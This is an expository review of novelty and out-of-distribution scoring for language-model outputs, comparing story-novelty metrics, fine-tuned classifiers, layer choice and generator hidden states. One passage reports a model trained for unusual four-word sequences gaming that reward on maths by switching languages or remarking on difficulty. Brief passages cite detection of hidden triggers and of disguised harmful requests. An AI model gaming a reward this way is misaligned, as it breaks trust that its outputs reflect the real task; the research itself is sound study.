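The study ran the same test on four other existing measures. One uses the file-compression program gzip to check how much a story's wording repeats that of the other stories. The Creativity Index looks for word sequences in the story that have no close match in the reference texts. The NoveltyBench classifier labels two texts as equivalent or not. LitBench is a model trained on human preferences between stories, and a story's score is how often the model ranks it above others. The table shows Cohen's *d*.

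| Measure | New plot | New setting | New style | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Compression | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.07 | 1.25 |
| Creativity Index | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| LitBench | −0.33 | −0.48 | −1.53 | −0.94 |
| GENIE | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Compression also passed the equivalence test, with an effect size of 1.25, which shows that the two statistics are largely unrelated. Of the edits, only new settings affected it strongly, and these tended to introduce unusual vocabulary.

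The Creativity Index, the NoveltyBench classifier and LitBench all failed the test. The Creativity Index rose about as much after a paraphrase as after every kind of edit, so a high value may reflect new wording rather than new content. LitBench gave lower scores to both edited and paraphrased stories. Namuduri and colleagues attribute this to awkward edits, such as a story retold by the canned goods in a shop. A preference model measures how much people would like a text, so a clumsy but original story can score below a polished and familiar one.

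### Comparing answers to questions

GENIE itself compares short answers about the stories instead of comparing vectors. It has five steps.

1. A language model lists the main features of creative writing several times, and the researchers group the lists into the six features above.
2. For each writing prompt, a model writes questions without seeing any story. A filter removes yes/no questions, hypothetical ones and those that cover two features, which leaves about 17 per prompt. The model then assigns each question to one feature.
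3. A second model answers every question for the new story and for each story in the reference population, in as few words as possible.
4. The same model rates how similar the new story's answer is to each reference answer on a four-point scale. It skips questions that a story does not answer.
5. The score for a feature is the average dissimilarity over its questions and over the reference stories.

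In symbols, with $Q_f$ for the questions about feature $f$, $P$ for the reference population and $a_q(x)$ for the answer to question $q$ in story $x$,

$$G_f(x) = \frac{1}{|Q_f|}\sum_{q \in Q_f} \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big(1 - \text{sim}\big(a_q(x), a_q(p)\big)\Big).$$

One story about an alien in a rainforest scored 0.73 on plot but 0.34 on setting. Keeping the scores separate lets a reader ignore style, which a single distance does not allow. The separation is imperfect, because editing the plot also raised the character score, with an effect size of 0.55.

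The paraphrase effect of 0.03 is an average over the six features. The individual effects ranged from −0.14 to 0.12, and all six passed the equivalence test. This is good evidence that short answers filter out most differences in wording, but they don't filter out everything. When the model could write answers of any length, the new scores agreed only moderately with the original ones (Kendall's tau between 0.46 and 0.61).

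People agreed moderately with the models at each step. Two annotators checked 50 questions against the rules for a valid question. Against their labels, the model's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.71 and 0.74. Two people also rated the similarity of each of 3,000 pairs of answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.59 between the two people and 0.66 between their average and the model. The model agreed with people most on point of view (0.83) and much less on plot (0.55), where the right answer is less clear.

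The method is also slow. On two data-centre graphics processors, answering the questions takes about 34 seconds per story, and comparing the answers with 50 reference stories takes another 28. At that rate, scoring the pharmacist's 5,000 answers would take about 86 hours against 50 references, or about 18 days against 500 reviewed answers. A sentence encoder could shorten this by finding a few candidates to compare with each answer, as in Deng's help desk.

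The researchers tested GENIE only on stories, and some of its rules would need changing for medical answers. Given the question "What dose does the answer recommend?", a model should return 5 mg for the reviewed answer and 50 mg for output B, however similar the rest of the text is. But under GENIE's instructions, the model replaces names with descriptions, such as "the baby whale" instead of "Aurora". The same rule could replace warfarin with "a blood thinner", which would hide a swap to another blood thinner.

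The score would also need to use the most similar reviewed answer instead of an average, so that a repeat of a single known error counts as familiar. Because a model writes the questions in advance, an error that none of them covers would not affect the score.

### Novelty as a learned judgement

Another approach is to train a classifier on people's judgments of which differences count. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent.

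The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses and trained DeBERTa, a language model that reads both texts together, as a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the remaining 100 pairs, they report 79% accuracy in the main text and 71% in an appendix. To count the different responses to a prompt, they compare each new response with a random member of each existing group. The new response joins the first group whose sampled member the classifier judges equivalent, or starts a new group if none matches.

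Small error rates compound in this procedure. Suppose the classifier wrongly matches 10% of different pairs, and its errors are independent. A new response compared with 50 groups would avoid a false match only 0.5% of the time. With a 1% error rate, it would avoid one 61% of the time. A classifier that works well for ten responses to one prompt could therefore miss most new errors in a search through hundreds of reviewed answers.

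Length may explain part of the classifier's poor result on GENIE's stories. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, note that the classifier can read only 512 tokens, while the stories were about 750 tokens long. Using the same labels, they trained a replacement that can read 8,192 tokens, and its accuracy was 78%.

A training method called DARLING uses this classifier. During training, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt. Each response's reward is its quality score from a reward model multiplied by the share of the other responses that the classifier judges different from it. Suppose two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these two differs from two of the other three, so its share is 2/3. The other two jokes each differ from all the rest, so their share is 1.

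Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for quality alone cut its number of distinct responses, by NoveltyBench's count, from 5.28 to 2.08. Training it with DARLING instead raised the number to 5.49. Some of that gain could come from shared mistakes, because the classifier used in DARLING's training and the one used for NoveltyBench's count learned from the same human labels.

When the researchers replaced the classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences, the number of distinct responses reached only 3.59. In maths, the model often earned this reward without producing a new solution, by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

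### Equal distance through different styles

One might expect a classifier trained on human judgements to keep a model from earning novelty through style. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of making Qwen3-8B more creative. DGRPO rewards quality multiplied by the average cosine distance between responses. DARLING uses the equivalence classifier. The paper's own method, creative priming, trains a separate model to write a short hint and leaves the responding model unchanged.

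In the versions compared here, all three methods also rewarded cosine distance from the original model's responses. The researchers then used a different encoder to compute a nearest-neighbour novelty score, which is the distance from each response to the closest of 64 original responses. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.256 for DGRPO, 0.247 for DARLING and 0.250 for creative priming, but the responses differed in style.

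| Feature | Original model | DGRPO | DARLING | Creative priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 260.8 | 22.7 | 410.0 | 140.6 |
| Sentence length, words | 12.88 | 5.37 | 11.42 | 20.87 |
| Share with a header | 0.247 | 0.001 | 0.464 | 0.004 |
| Share with bold text | 0.813 | 0.005 | 0.882 | 0.399 |
| Share with a list | 0.430 | 0.005 | 0.860 | 0.081 |
| Shift in function words | – | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.045 |

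The last row is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each method's use of common function words and the original model's, where 0 means identical use. DARLING made responses 57% longer, doubled the use of lists and changed function-word use the most. DGRPO cut the average response to about 23 tokens.

Albalak and colleagues conclude that much of DARLING's distance from the original responses reflects style rather than content. This is plausible, but the table shows only that the style changed, not how much of the distance that change explains. To measure this, they could have rewritten DARLING's responses in the original style and computed the distances again. Creative priming also changed the style, producing much longer sentences and far fewer lists.

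DARLING did change some content. Asked to name a fighter from the UFC, a mixed martial arts league, the original model chose Conor McGregor, while DARLING's version named Khabib Nurmagomedov and added a bulleted analysis. DGRPO's version named the same man in a single line. The equivalence classifier alone doesn't explain the style shift. Without the extra reward for cosine distance, DARLING's average distance was only 0.101, so most of the movement came from rewarding embedding distance.

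Style doesn't dominate every comparison between embeddings. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared the variety of about 800 essays by people and 800 by language models on the same topics. With a style encoder, the human essays were much more varied, with an average distance between essays of 0.348, against 0.089 for the model essays. With the sentence encoder all-mpnet, the averages were almost equal, at 0.825 and 0.824. Differences in topic probably account for most of the all-mpnet distances, leaving little room for style. A nearest-neighbour score usually compares a text with others on its own topic, so style could matter more there than these averages suggest.

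### From stories to factual answers

Paraphrase would have a similarly small effect on medical answers only if the rewordings were as restrained as GENIE's, which hardly changed its style score, unlike Adeola's long rewrites, and if the familiar answers were as varied as the stories. Cosine distance could pass the equivalence test only if the original scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.025. If the pharmacist's answers follow one template and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, the same shift of 0.006 would give a reworded answer about a 4% chance of reaching the top 1%.

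The weak response to plot is more likely to carry over beyond fiction. A wrong dose may change only one token, whereas a new plot changes many sentences, so the dose should generally be even harder to detect. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) provides some direct evidence from maths. It tested cosine distance on solutions to maths problems, using two general encoders and two built for code. In the harder comparisons, none of the four reliably captured differences in approach beyond coarse surface differences. The study examined how solutions work, not whether they are correct, but it shows that the weakness isn't confined to fiction.

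For a pharmacist, an equivalence classifier would need new labels that record whether, after checking one answer, she would still need to check the other. Zhang and colleagues chose prompts that allow many valid answers and left out real user requests for one specific fact. Their definition also depends on what would benefit a user, and a user gains nothing from a second answer with a wrong dose. DARLING's classifier for maths shows that changing the labels is possible, but its 89% accuracy measures agreement with labels from another language model, not with experts.

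The style results would matter for medical answers if a new version of the assistant wrote differently from the version that produced the reference set. If every answer became longer and gained a list, all the scores might rise together, leaving the ranking much the same. If only some answers changed this way, they could move to the top of the ranking without containing anything new. The pharmacist could test for this by having the new version restate a few dozen reviewed answers, checking that the facts are unchanged, and seeing where the restatements rank.

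## Features from fine-tuned classifiers and the layer they come from

A novelty score can also use the hidden states of a fine-tuned classifier. Fine-tuning changes these states, so the training labels largely determine what the distances between states reflect.

### How labels reshape the vectors

The last step of a classifier turns a text's vector $z$ into a probability for each label $c$:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{w_c\cdot z + b_c}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot z + b_j}},$$

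where training sets the weights $w_c$ and the constants $b_c$. The loss is $-\log p_y$ for the correct label $y$. With two labels, it depends on $z$ only through one direction, $w_1 - w_2$. RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model related to BERT, has vectors of 768 dimensions, so the loss doesn't require the other 767 directions to hold anything.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured the effect of training on 20NewsGroups, a collection of forum posts on 20 topics. In RoBERTa before fine-tuning, the average vectors of two topics were typically 1.5 degrees apart, while a post lay 4.3 degrees from its topic's average. After one pass through the training data, the topics were 91 degrees apart and a post lay 19.6 degrees from its topic's average. Posts on the same topic therefore spread out, and became more tightly clustered only relative to the distance between topics.

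This arrangement suits the class-wise Mahalanobis distance, which assumes that each class forms a cluster, as Bolluyt and Comaniciu note. If the clusters are Gaussian with a shared covariance and the classes are equally common, the squared distances $M_k$ also give the classifier's probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{-M_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-M_j/2}}.$$

Only the differences between the squared distances affect these probabilities. A text with squared distances of 1 and 9 to two classes has a 98.2% probability of belonging to the first, and so does a text with squared distances of 101 and 109. The second text is far from both classes, but this can only be seen from its distance to the nearest class, because the classifier's confidence is the same for both texts.

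An error unrelated to the labels can vanish from this space, but shrinkage alone doesn't reduce its Mahalanobis distance. Suppose that familiar answers have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and changing 5 mg to 50 mg moves an answer 4 units from the centre. The change adds 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If training shrinks everything along this direction tenfold, the standard deviation becomes 0.1 and the move becomes 0.4, so the change still adds 16. The straight-line distance would fall from 4 to 0.4.

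The Mahalanobis distance misses the error if the difference between the two doses shrinks more than other familiar differences do. If the doses end up 0.01 apart while the standard deviation stays at 0.1, the change adds only 0.01. Common numerical fixes can also hide the error. For example, adding 0.1 to every variance would cut the 16 in the shrunken space to about 1.5.

### Semantic shift and background shift

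Whether fine-tuning helps depends on whether the new texts belong to new classes (semantic shift) or differ only in source, genre or style (non-semantic shift). *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) calls the second kind background shift. It distinguishes the two by whether the change is in semantic features, which correlate strongly with the label, or in background features, which do not depend on it. For example, if the labels are "positive" and "negative", moving from IMDB film reviews to GoodReads book reviews is a background shift. When both shifts happen at once, the more prominent one determines the category.

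"Semantic" here is defined relative to the labels, so it does not cover everything a text asserts. If a classifier sorts medical answers by subject, changing 5 mg to 50 mg leaves the label unchanged, so the dose is a background feature, like the formatting.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, tested the two shifts separately with RoBERTa-base. For background shift, they paired two collections of film reviews, and two of online comments labelled for toxicity, using each collection in turn as the reference set. For semantic shift, they held out some classes from two collections of news and two of requests to digital assistants. The table shows FPR95, here the share of OOD texts that are misclassified as familiar.

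| Features and distance | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, Mahalanobis | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Pretrained, nearest neighbour | 28.7% | 63.9% |
| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuned, nearest neighbour | 81.0% | 32.8% |

Switching the distance formula changed these figures by at most 7 percentage points, while fine-tuning changed them by 31 to 52. Fine-tuning improved the detection of new classes but badly hurt the detection of new sources.

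The averages for background shift combine very different cases. With pretrained features and the Mahalanobis distance, fewer than 2% of the OOD film reviews were classified as familiar, but 44% and 74% of the OOD comments were. The passages in one film-review collection average 19 tokens, and the full reviews in the other average 230, so length alone could nearly separate them. The near-perfect result on film reviews is therefore weak evidence that pretrained features would detect a subtler change of source.

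To explain the harm, the researchers tracked how the vectors changed during fine-tuning on the short reviews. They trained simple classifiers to recover a sentence's length from its vector and to detect whether two neighbouring words were in the wrong order. Both became less accurate as fine-tuning continued, and the AUROC for the long reviews also fell. As these results would predict, methods that kept the model closer to its pretrained state reduced the damage. Training the final step alone before training the whole model cut FPR95 on background shift from 81.0% to 60.3%, although it raised FPR95 on semantic shift from 33.9% to 41.6%.

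### Near-perfect detection without fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues seem to reach a more favourable conclusion about pretrained features, which they call near perfect for out-of-domain text. They also used RoBERTa-base and compared the pretrained model with versions fine-tuned in several ways. The table shows FPR95 for the Mahalanobis distance, with standard classifier training in the last column.

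| Reference set and OOD set | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts, then short passages paired with claims | 0% | 28.5% |
| Forum posts, then film reviews | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| Long film reviews, then short ones | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| Some news topics, then other news topics | 93.9% | 46.7% |

The last row is the exception. Its texts come from one source and only the topics are new, and the pretrained features missed nearly all of the new topics. The failure looked worse with the Mahalanobis distance, which had an AUROC of 0.550 on pretrained features, close to chance, than with the nearest-neighbour distance, which reached 0.816. Fine-tuning raised the two scores to 0.877 and 0.925, respectively.

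The two studies mostly agree when compared on the same kinds of shift. Uppaal and colleagues class the first two rows as semantic shift, but the source, genre and length change along with the subject. Chen, Yang and colleagues put such pairs in a separate group, where pretrained features also did well. With forum posts as the reference set, only 0.01% of the OOD texts were wrongly classified as familiar. Pretrained features do well when the source changes, with or without new classes, while fine-tuned features do better when only the classes change.

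Uppaal and colleagues attribute the harm to the gaps that fine-tuning opens between classes. Before fine-tuning, all the forum posts form one cluster, and texts from another source form a separate one. Afterwards, the posts form 20 clusters. The model then places an unfamiliar text between the classes it most resembles, closer to familiar posts than before.

The length of training matters for the same reason. When the reference set was forum posts and the OOD set was passages paired with claims, the AUROC of one fine-tuned version fell from 0.955 after one pass through the data to 0.919 after ten. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, also found that detection worsened between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps, with one exception, even though the classifiers showed no sign of overfitting. Both papers recommend stopping early, which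 is sensible when the new texts come from another source. On new topics within the news collection, however, fine-tuning improved detection.

The pharmacist's answers all come from one assistant and cover similar subjects, so her problem is closest to the last row of the table. Fine-tuning could help her if the labels separate the kinds of answer she cares about. But if a new version of the assistant writes differently, the pretrained features would probably respond more strongly, whether or not the facts had changed.

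### Combining two feature spaces

Since nobody knows in advance which shift will occur, Chen, Yang and colleagues combined both kinds of feature in a score called GNOME. They compute one Mahalanobis distance from the pretrained model and one from the fine-tuned model. Written so that a high value means novel, the score is

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{M_{\text{pre}}(x)-m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{M_{\text{ft}}(x)-m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right),$$

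where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on held-out familiar texts.

The rescaling keeps one space from dominating. Suppose familiar answers have a mean distance of 700 with a standard deviation of 40 in the pretrained space, and a mean of 800 with a standard deviation of 200 in the fine-tuned space. An answer from a new source, with distances of 860 and 800, scores $(4 + 0)/2 = 2$. An ordinary answer, with distances of 700 and 1,000, scores $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$. Averaging the raw distances would give 830 and 850 and rank the ordinary answer as more novel.

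GNOME had an FPR95 of 36.9% on background shift and 36.1% on semantic shift. Its average was 36.5%, compared with 44.6% for the best single method, a classifier trained with an additional loss that separates the classes more widely. Averaging the scores of five fine-tuned classifiers did worse, at 55.4%, so GNOME's gain came from adding a different kind of feature and not simply from using more models. The gain was smaller with other language models, where GNOME averaged 44.9% (RoBERTa-large) and 51.0% (BERT), mainly because their pretrained features were worse at detecting background shift.

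This is a reasonable compromise for a system that should reject anything unusual, but it brings back some of the sensitivity to style that fine-tuning removed, so a known error in new words could move up the pharmacist's list. She would learn more from seeing the two distances separately. A high pretrained distance with an ordinary fine-tuned distance would suggest new wording or a new source, though it could also come from content that the labels ignore.

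### Larger models

The experiments described so far used models with at most 355 million parameters. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) repeated this kind of test on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. When the OOD texts came from other datasets, the untuned models again detected them nearly perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.99 for both cosine and Mahalanobis distance.

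They then took requests about banking or travel, used half of the request types as the reference set and treated the rest as new.

| Model, cosine distance | Banking, AUROC | Travel, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| LLaMA-65B, untuned | 0.956 | 0.976 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 0.964 | 0.978 |

The largest untuned model nearly matched the fine-tuned small one, so the weakness of pretrained features on new classes shrinks as models get larger. However, these were short requests with clearly different purposes, and telling a transfer request from a balance enquiry is much easier than noticing that a dose has changed.

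Fine-tuning a classifier usually means replacing the part of the model that predicts the next word with a classification step. Liu and colleagues instead trained the model to write the label as text. In a test with film-review sentences as the reference set, this damaged distance-based detection less than the usual method did, apparently because the label clusters stayed well separated from unfamiliar texts. It's a promising option for anyone who has to train a classifier anyway, although the models tested are now more than three years old.

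A more recent method avoids fine-tuning. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fine-tuning paradox" for the conflict between training for a task and keeping a space in which unfamiliar texts stand out. Its detector uses three untuned sentence encoders and compares each text's neighbourhood with those of safe texts. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the harmful texts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe texts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method.

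Background shift could explain part of this result. The safe texts were mostly instructions to assistants, so the detector could succeed by telling tweets from instructions, and harmless tweets might look novel too. But the researchers also tested harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and report 75% fewer wrongly flagged prompts than with traditional methods. So some of the detector's success probably reflects more than the source of the text, but the 2.0% figure doesn't show how much.

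### Choosing a layer

Most detectors use the last layer or the one before it, where the labels have had the most influence. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) tested this choice on more than 180 pairs of datasets in four languages. The classifiers were fine-tuned from BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller related model, and had between 2 and 150 labels. The last layer was rarely the best, and the best layer varied with the OOD texts.

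A reviewer can't choose the best layer without examples of the out-of-distribution texts she wants to detect. The researchers instead compute a novelty score for each text at every layer and fit a standard anomaly detector to the lists of scores from the reference set, which requires no out-of-distribution texts. The lists can reveal patterns that an average hides. Suppose familiar texts score close to 1, 2 and 3 at three successive layers. A new text with scores of 3, 2 and 1 has the same average, but its list is unlike any in the reference set.

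The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, which here is the share of familiar texts wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector flags 95% of the OOD texts.

| Score at each layer | Last layer only | Average over layers | Best anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance to nearest text | 0.92, 22% | 0.93, 25% | 0.99, 2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92, 25% | 0.74, 59% | 0.94, 19% |

The 0.99 is somewhat optimistic because it is the best score from many combinations tried on the same test pairs. Another anomaly detector, the isolation forest, counts how many random splits it takes to separate a text's list from the others. It improved on the last layer for every distance tested.

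Colombo and colleagues combine the layers earlier. Their detector, TRUSTED, averages a text's vectors over all layers and then computes how central the result is among reference texts with the same predicted label. It projects all the vectors onto a random direction $u$, finds the share of reference texts on each side of the new text and keeps the smaller share. Averaging over many directions gives the depth

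$$D(z) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\min\{F_u(u\cdot z),\, 1-F_u(u\cdot z)\}\big],$$

where $F_u$ is the share of reference texts with a projection no larger than the new text's. A text near the middle has a depth close to 0.5, and one at the edge has a depth close to 0.

Computing a depth score along random directions avoids inverting a covariance matrix, which helps when there are few reference texts. But in 768 dimensions, a random direction typically captures less than 4% of a change confined to one axis. If changing a dose in the text moves its vector along a single low-variance direction, the depth score would barely change, whereas a Mahalanobis distance could magnify the move.

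Across 1,440 configurations of older models, TRUSTED had an average AUROC of 0.970, compared with 0.938 for the Mahalanobis distance in the last layer. Averaging the layers improved the depth score, which had an AUROC of 0.926 with the last layer alone, but lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance to 0.812.

Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the opposite for the Mahalanobis distance. RoBERTa classifiers usually represent a text by the last-layer hidden state of a special token at its start. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens and layers instead raised the AUROC from 0.967 to 0.993 and cut the share of OOD texts misclassified as familiar from 17.4% to 3.1%. The disagreement may come from how the covariance was estimated. Colombo and colleagues measured distance only within the predicted class, which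 leaves fewer texts for each covariance matrix than the standard method of pooling all classes.

Most of the gain from averaging came from background shift. When the reference set was short film reviews and the OOD set was long ones, AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.976. It rose only from 0.834 to 0.838 on new news topics, and from 0.976 to 0.979 on new kinds of request. A simple classifier could recover a sentence's length category 49% of the time from the usual vector and 91% from the averaged one. Other linguistic features also became easier to recover, so the difference isn't only about length. Still, using more layers could raise the benchmark score and give the pharmacist a worse list, with long answers at the top.

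There is no general rule for picking a single layer in newer models either. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* places the clearest signs of hidden triggers in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2.

### A safety classifier that flags unfamiliar requests

*AdaptiveGuard* fine-tunes GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on safe and unsafe requests and averages the second-to-last layer's hidden states over the tokens. It then updates the classifier using any request far from both classes.

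The researchers tested it on 1,050 harmful requests in disguised forms and 954 ordinary requests, some safe and some unsafe. It caught 95.5% of the disguised requests, and 96.8% of the requests it flagged were disguised. These figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary requests. The expected rate was 1%, because the threshold was the 99th percentile of the distances in the training set. Maciejewski and colleagues described this problem, in which a threshold set on the texts used for fitting flags too many new ones.

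The disguises changed the form of the requests but kept the harmful intent, so this was mainly a background shift, the kind that fine-tuning usually makes harder to detect. *AdaptiveGuard* probably did well partly because its training included about 17,000 disguised requests from another collection, with an additional loss that separated them from ordinary requests. The result shows that a classifier can learn to react to unusual form, but it gives little evidence about whether one can detect a new kind of content in ordinary-looking text.

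### Labels for reviewing answers

A classifier for the pharmacist needs labels under which a new kind of error counts as a semantic shift. The table compares three possibilities.

| Labels | What could look new | What the distance would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the answer | A subject without a label | Any error on a familiar subject |
| Correct or incorrect | An error unlike both groups | A new error that resembles correct answers |
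| Kind of error, or no error | A kind of error without a label | A new case of a known kind |

The third option fits her task best. If the labels include "wrong dose" and "missed interaction", an answer that recommends unsafe storage might fall outside both clusters. But a tenfold overdose and a slight one would share a label, as would wrong doses of two different drugs. A dosing mistake nobody had seen before could still have a small distance, so she should also use the predicted label and read any answer the classifier marks as a wrong dose, however familiar it looks.

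Output B, the near-copy with a changed dose, is still hard to classify because the correct label depends on which dose suits the drug, and the classifier may not learn this from a few hundred examples. If it labels B "no error", B's vector will probably be close to those of correct answers. The same can happen with errors that the colleague missed, because the training data labels them as correct.

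Some kinds of error may have only one or two reviewed examples. When Liu and colleagues used a single example per class, Mahalanobis distance performed at chance, while cosine distance reached AUROCs of 0.905 on banking requests and 0.910 on travel requests. For rare errors, a nearest-neighbour search would therefore be safer than fitting a Gaussian to each class.

It is hard to predict how well a new kind of error would stand out. In Chen, Yang and colleagues' tests, 1% and 12% of texts from unseen classes passed as familiar in the two collections of requests, but 58% and 64% did in the two news collections. Medical errors may be more like the news topics, since a wrong dose and a missed interaction can appear in nearly identical answers. The pharmacist could estimate this by leaving one known kind of error out of training and checking where answers with that error rank.

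A classifier trained on labels from some sources may also work less well on a new one. Saghir's classifier, trained on toxic text from two sources, had an AUROC of about 0.65 on held-out texts from each, but only 0.555 on comments from a third. If a new version of the assistant makes familiar kinds of error in different ways, a classifier trained on the old version's answers could misplace those errors, and the distances would be unreliable until someone labelled some of the new answers.

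## Hidden states of the model that wrote the output

The policy computes its hidden states as it generates the output, so using them requires no labels or separate training run, unlike scoring with a classifier. The hidden states also reflect information that the finished text leaves out.

Most current assistants are decoder-only models, which process the prompt and the answer as one sequence of tokens. The hidden state at each token of the answer can therefore depend on the prompt as well as the earlier part of the answer. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a four-year-old, and the assistant repeats a sentence that it once gave, correctly, to an adult. A sentence encoder that reads only the answer produces the same vector both times, so the nearest-neighbour distance is 0. The assistant's hidden states differ because the questions differ, so they could show that something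 about this answer is new.

The last layer's hidden state also determines which token the model expects next. In simplified form, with $h_t$ for that state at token $t$ and a learned vector $u_v$ for each possible token $v$,

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{u_v\cdot h_t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot h_t}}.$$

If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.5 and "50" a probability of 0.4, the answer contains only the number it picked, but the hidden state just before that number also reflects how close the two probabilities were.

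Hidden states can also contain information about small errors. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues trained probes on hidden states to recognise incorrect tool calls, such as a request to another program with one wrong value in it. Across 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. This is encouraging because a wrong value in a tool call is a lot like a wrong dose. But the probes learned which directions matter from labelled errors, and a distance is computed without labels.

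### Input and output vectors

Ren and colleagues did the founding study of novelty scores computed from a text generator's own hidden states. Their models had an encoder that reads the source text and a decoder that writes the output. They averaged the encoder's final-layer states over the source text to get an input vector, and the decoder's final-layer states over the output to get an output vector. A decoder-only model uses one stack of layers for both reading and writing, so the input vector is the average of its states over the prompt, and the output vector is the average over the answer.

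The input vector exists before the model writes anything. It can show that a question is unusual, but three answers to the same question all have the same input vector.

For the relative Mahalanobis distance, the researchers fitted the reference Gaussian to the decoder's output vectors for 10,000 human-written BBC summaries. They fitted the background Gaussian to the model's own summaries of 10,000 web pages, which avoids the need for human ones. The model's summaries may also contain the faults it tends to make on unfamiliar material, which sharpens the contrast with the reference.

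The table gives AUROCs for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with BBC articles as the familiar texts. Perplexity measures how improbable the words of an output are, on average, under the model that wrote it. The trained classifier learned to separate reference vectors from background vectors.

| Score | Article vectors | Summary vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | 0.424 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.651 | 0.944 |
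| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Distance to the 1,000th neighbour | 0.887 | 0.860 |
| Trained classifier | 0.997 | 0.989 |

The perplexity result means that the model usually assigned slightly higher probability to the words in its summaries of unfamiliar articles than to those in its summaries of BBC ones. Both Mahalanobis scores did far better on the same summaries. Ren and colleagues suggest that poor summaries look very different from the human-written references. For some CNN articles, for example, the entire summary was "All images are copyrighted".

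Summary vectors beat article vectors only with the two Mahalanobis scores. The article vectors contained enough information for a classifier to tell the publishers apart almost perfectly, but the Mahalanobis distance gave that information too little weight.

The researchers report that output vectors worked better for summaries and input vectors for translations. For translations from English into French, the better choice also depends on the distance formula. Input vectors did better on eight of nine test sets with the relative distance, mostly by 0.02 or less, while output vectors did better on eight of nine with the plain distance, by as much as 0.126. I would not treat either kind of vector as the default for a new task.

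### Legal texts that looked familiar

The method failed on one translation set, a collection of legal texts. The plain distance was close to chance, and the relative distance fell to 0.389 with input vectors and 0.355 with output vectors. The output figure means that a random legal translation had a 35.5% chance of looking more novel than a random familiar one. That figure dropped to 0.259 when the background was changed to single sentences from web pages.

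Ren and colleagues suggest that shared wording may explain this. The legal set's single-word overlap with the training data was 48.8%, higher than the 45.4% for held-out text from the same source as the training data. When they combined the overlap for sequences of one to four words, the legal set scored 7.7% and the held-out text 8.3%.

The count shows that the legal texts reuse the training data's wording about as much as familiar texts do, but not that the wording caused the low scores. To test that, the researchers would have had to reword the legal texts without changing their meaning, then score them again.

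The published figures for the nine sets give the explanation some support. Sets with more combined overlap tended to look less novel, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between overlap and the relative output AUROC. But translation quality correlates with that AUROC at least as strongly, at −0.85. The legal set had the best translations, with an average of 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic quality score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for the held-out text. Familiar wording may have made the legal texts both easy to translate and close to the reference set, and nine averages can't separate these effects.

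Whether 0.355 is a failure also depends on the purpose. Leaving the legal translations until last is reasonable if the goal is to find bad translations, but a reviewer who wants to find subjects that nobody has reviewed would miss this one. The pharmacist would likewise miss a new kind of error if it appeared in the same vocabulary as the answers she has reviewed.

### Deciding which summaries to show

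Ren and colleagues also used their score for selective generation, where a system shows an output only if its predicted quality is high enough. Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale of 1 to 5, with three ratings per summary. The average rating was about 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit posts and 1.9 for chat dialogues.

The researchers combined novelty with perplexity by adding their percentile ranks, because the raw scores are on different scales. A summary with higher perplexity than 60% of the others and higher novelty than 90% gets a combined score of 150 out of 200. The table shows each score's agreement with the ratings as Kendall's tau, with signs set so that a higher value is better.

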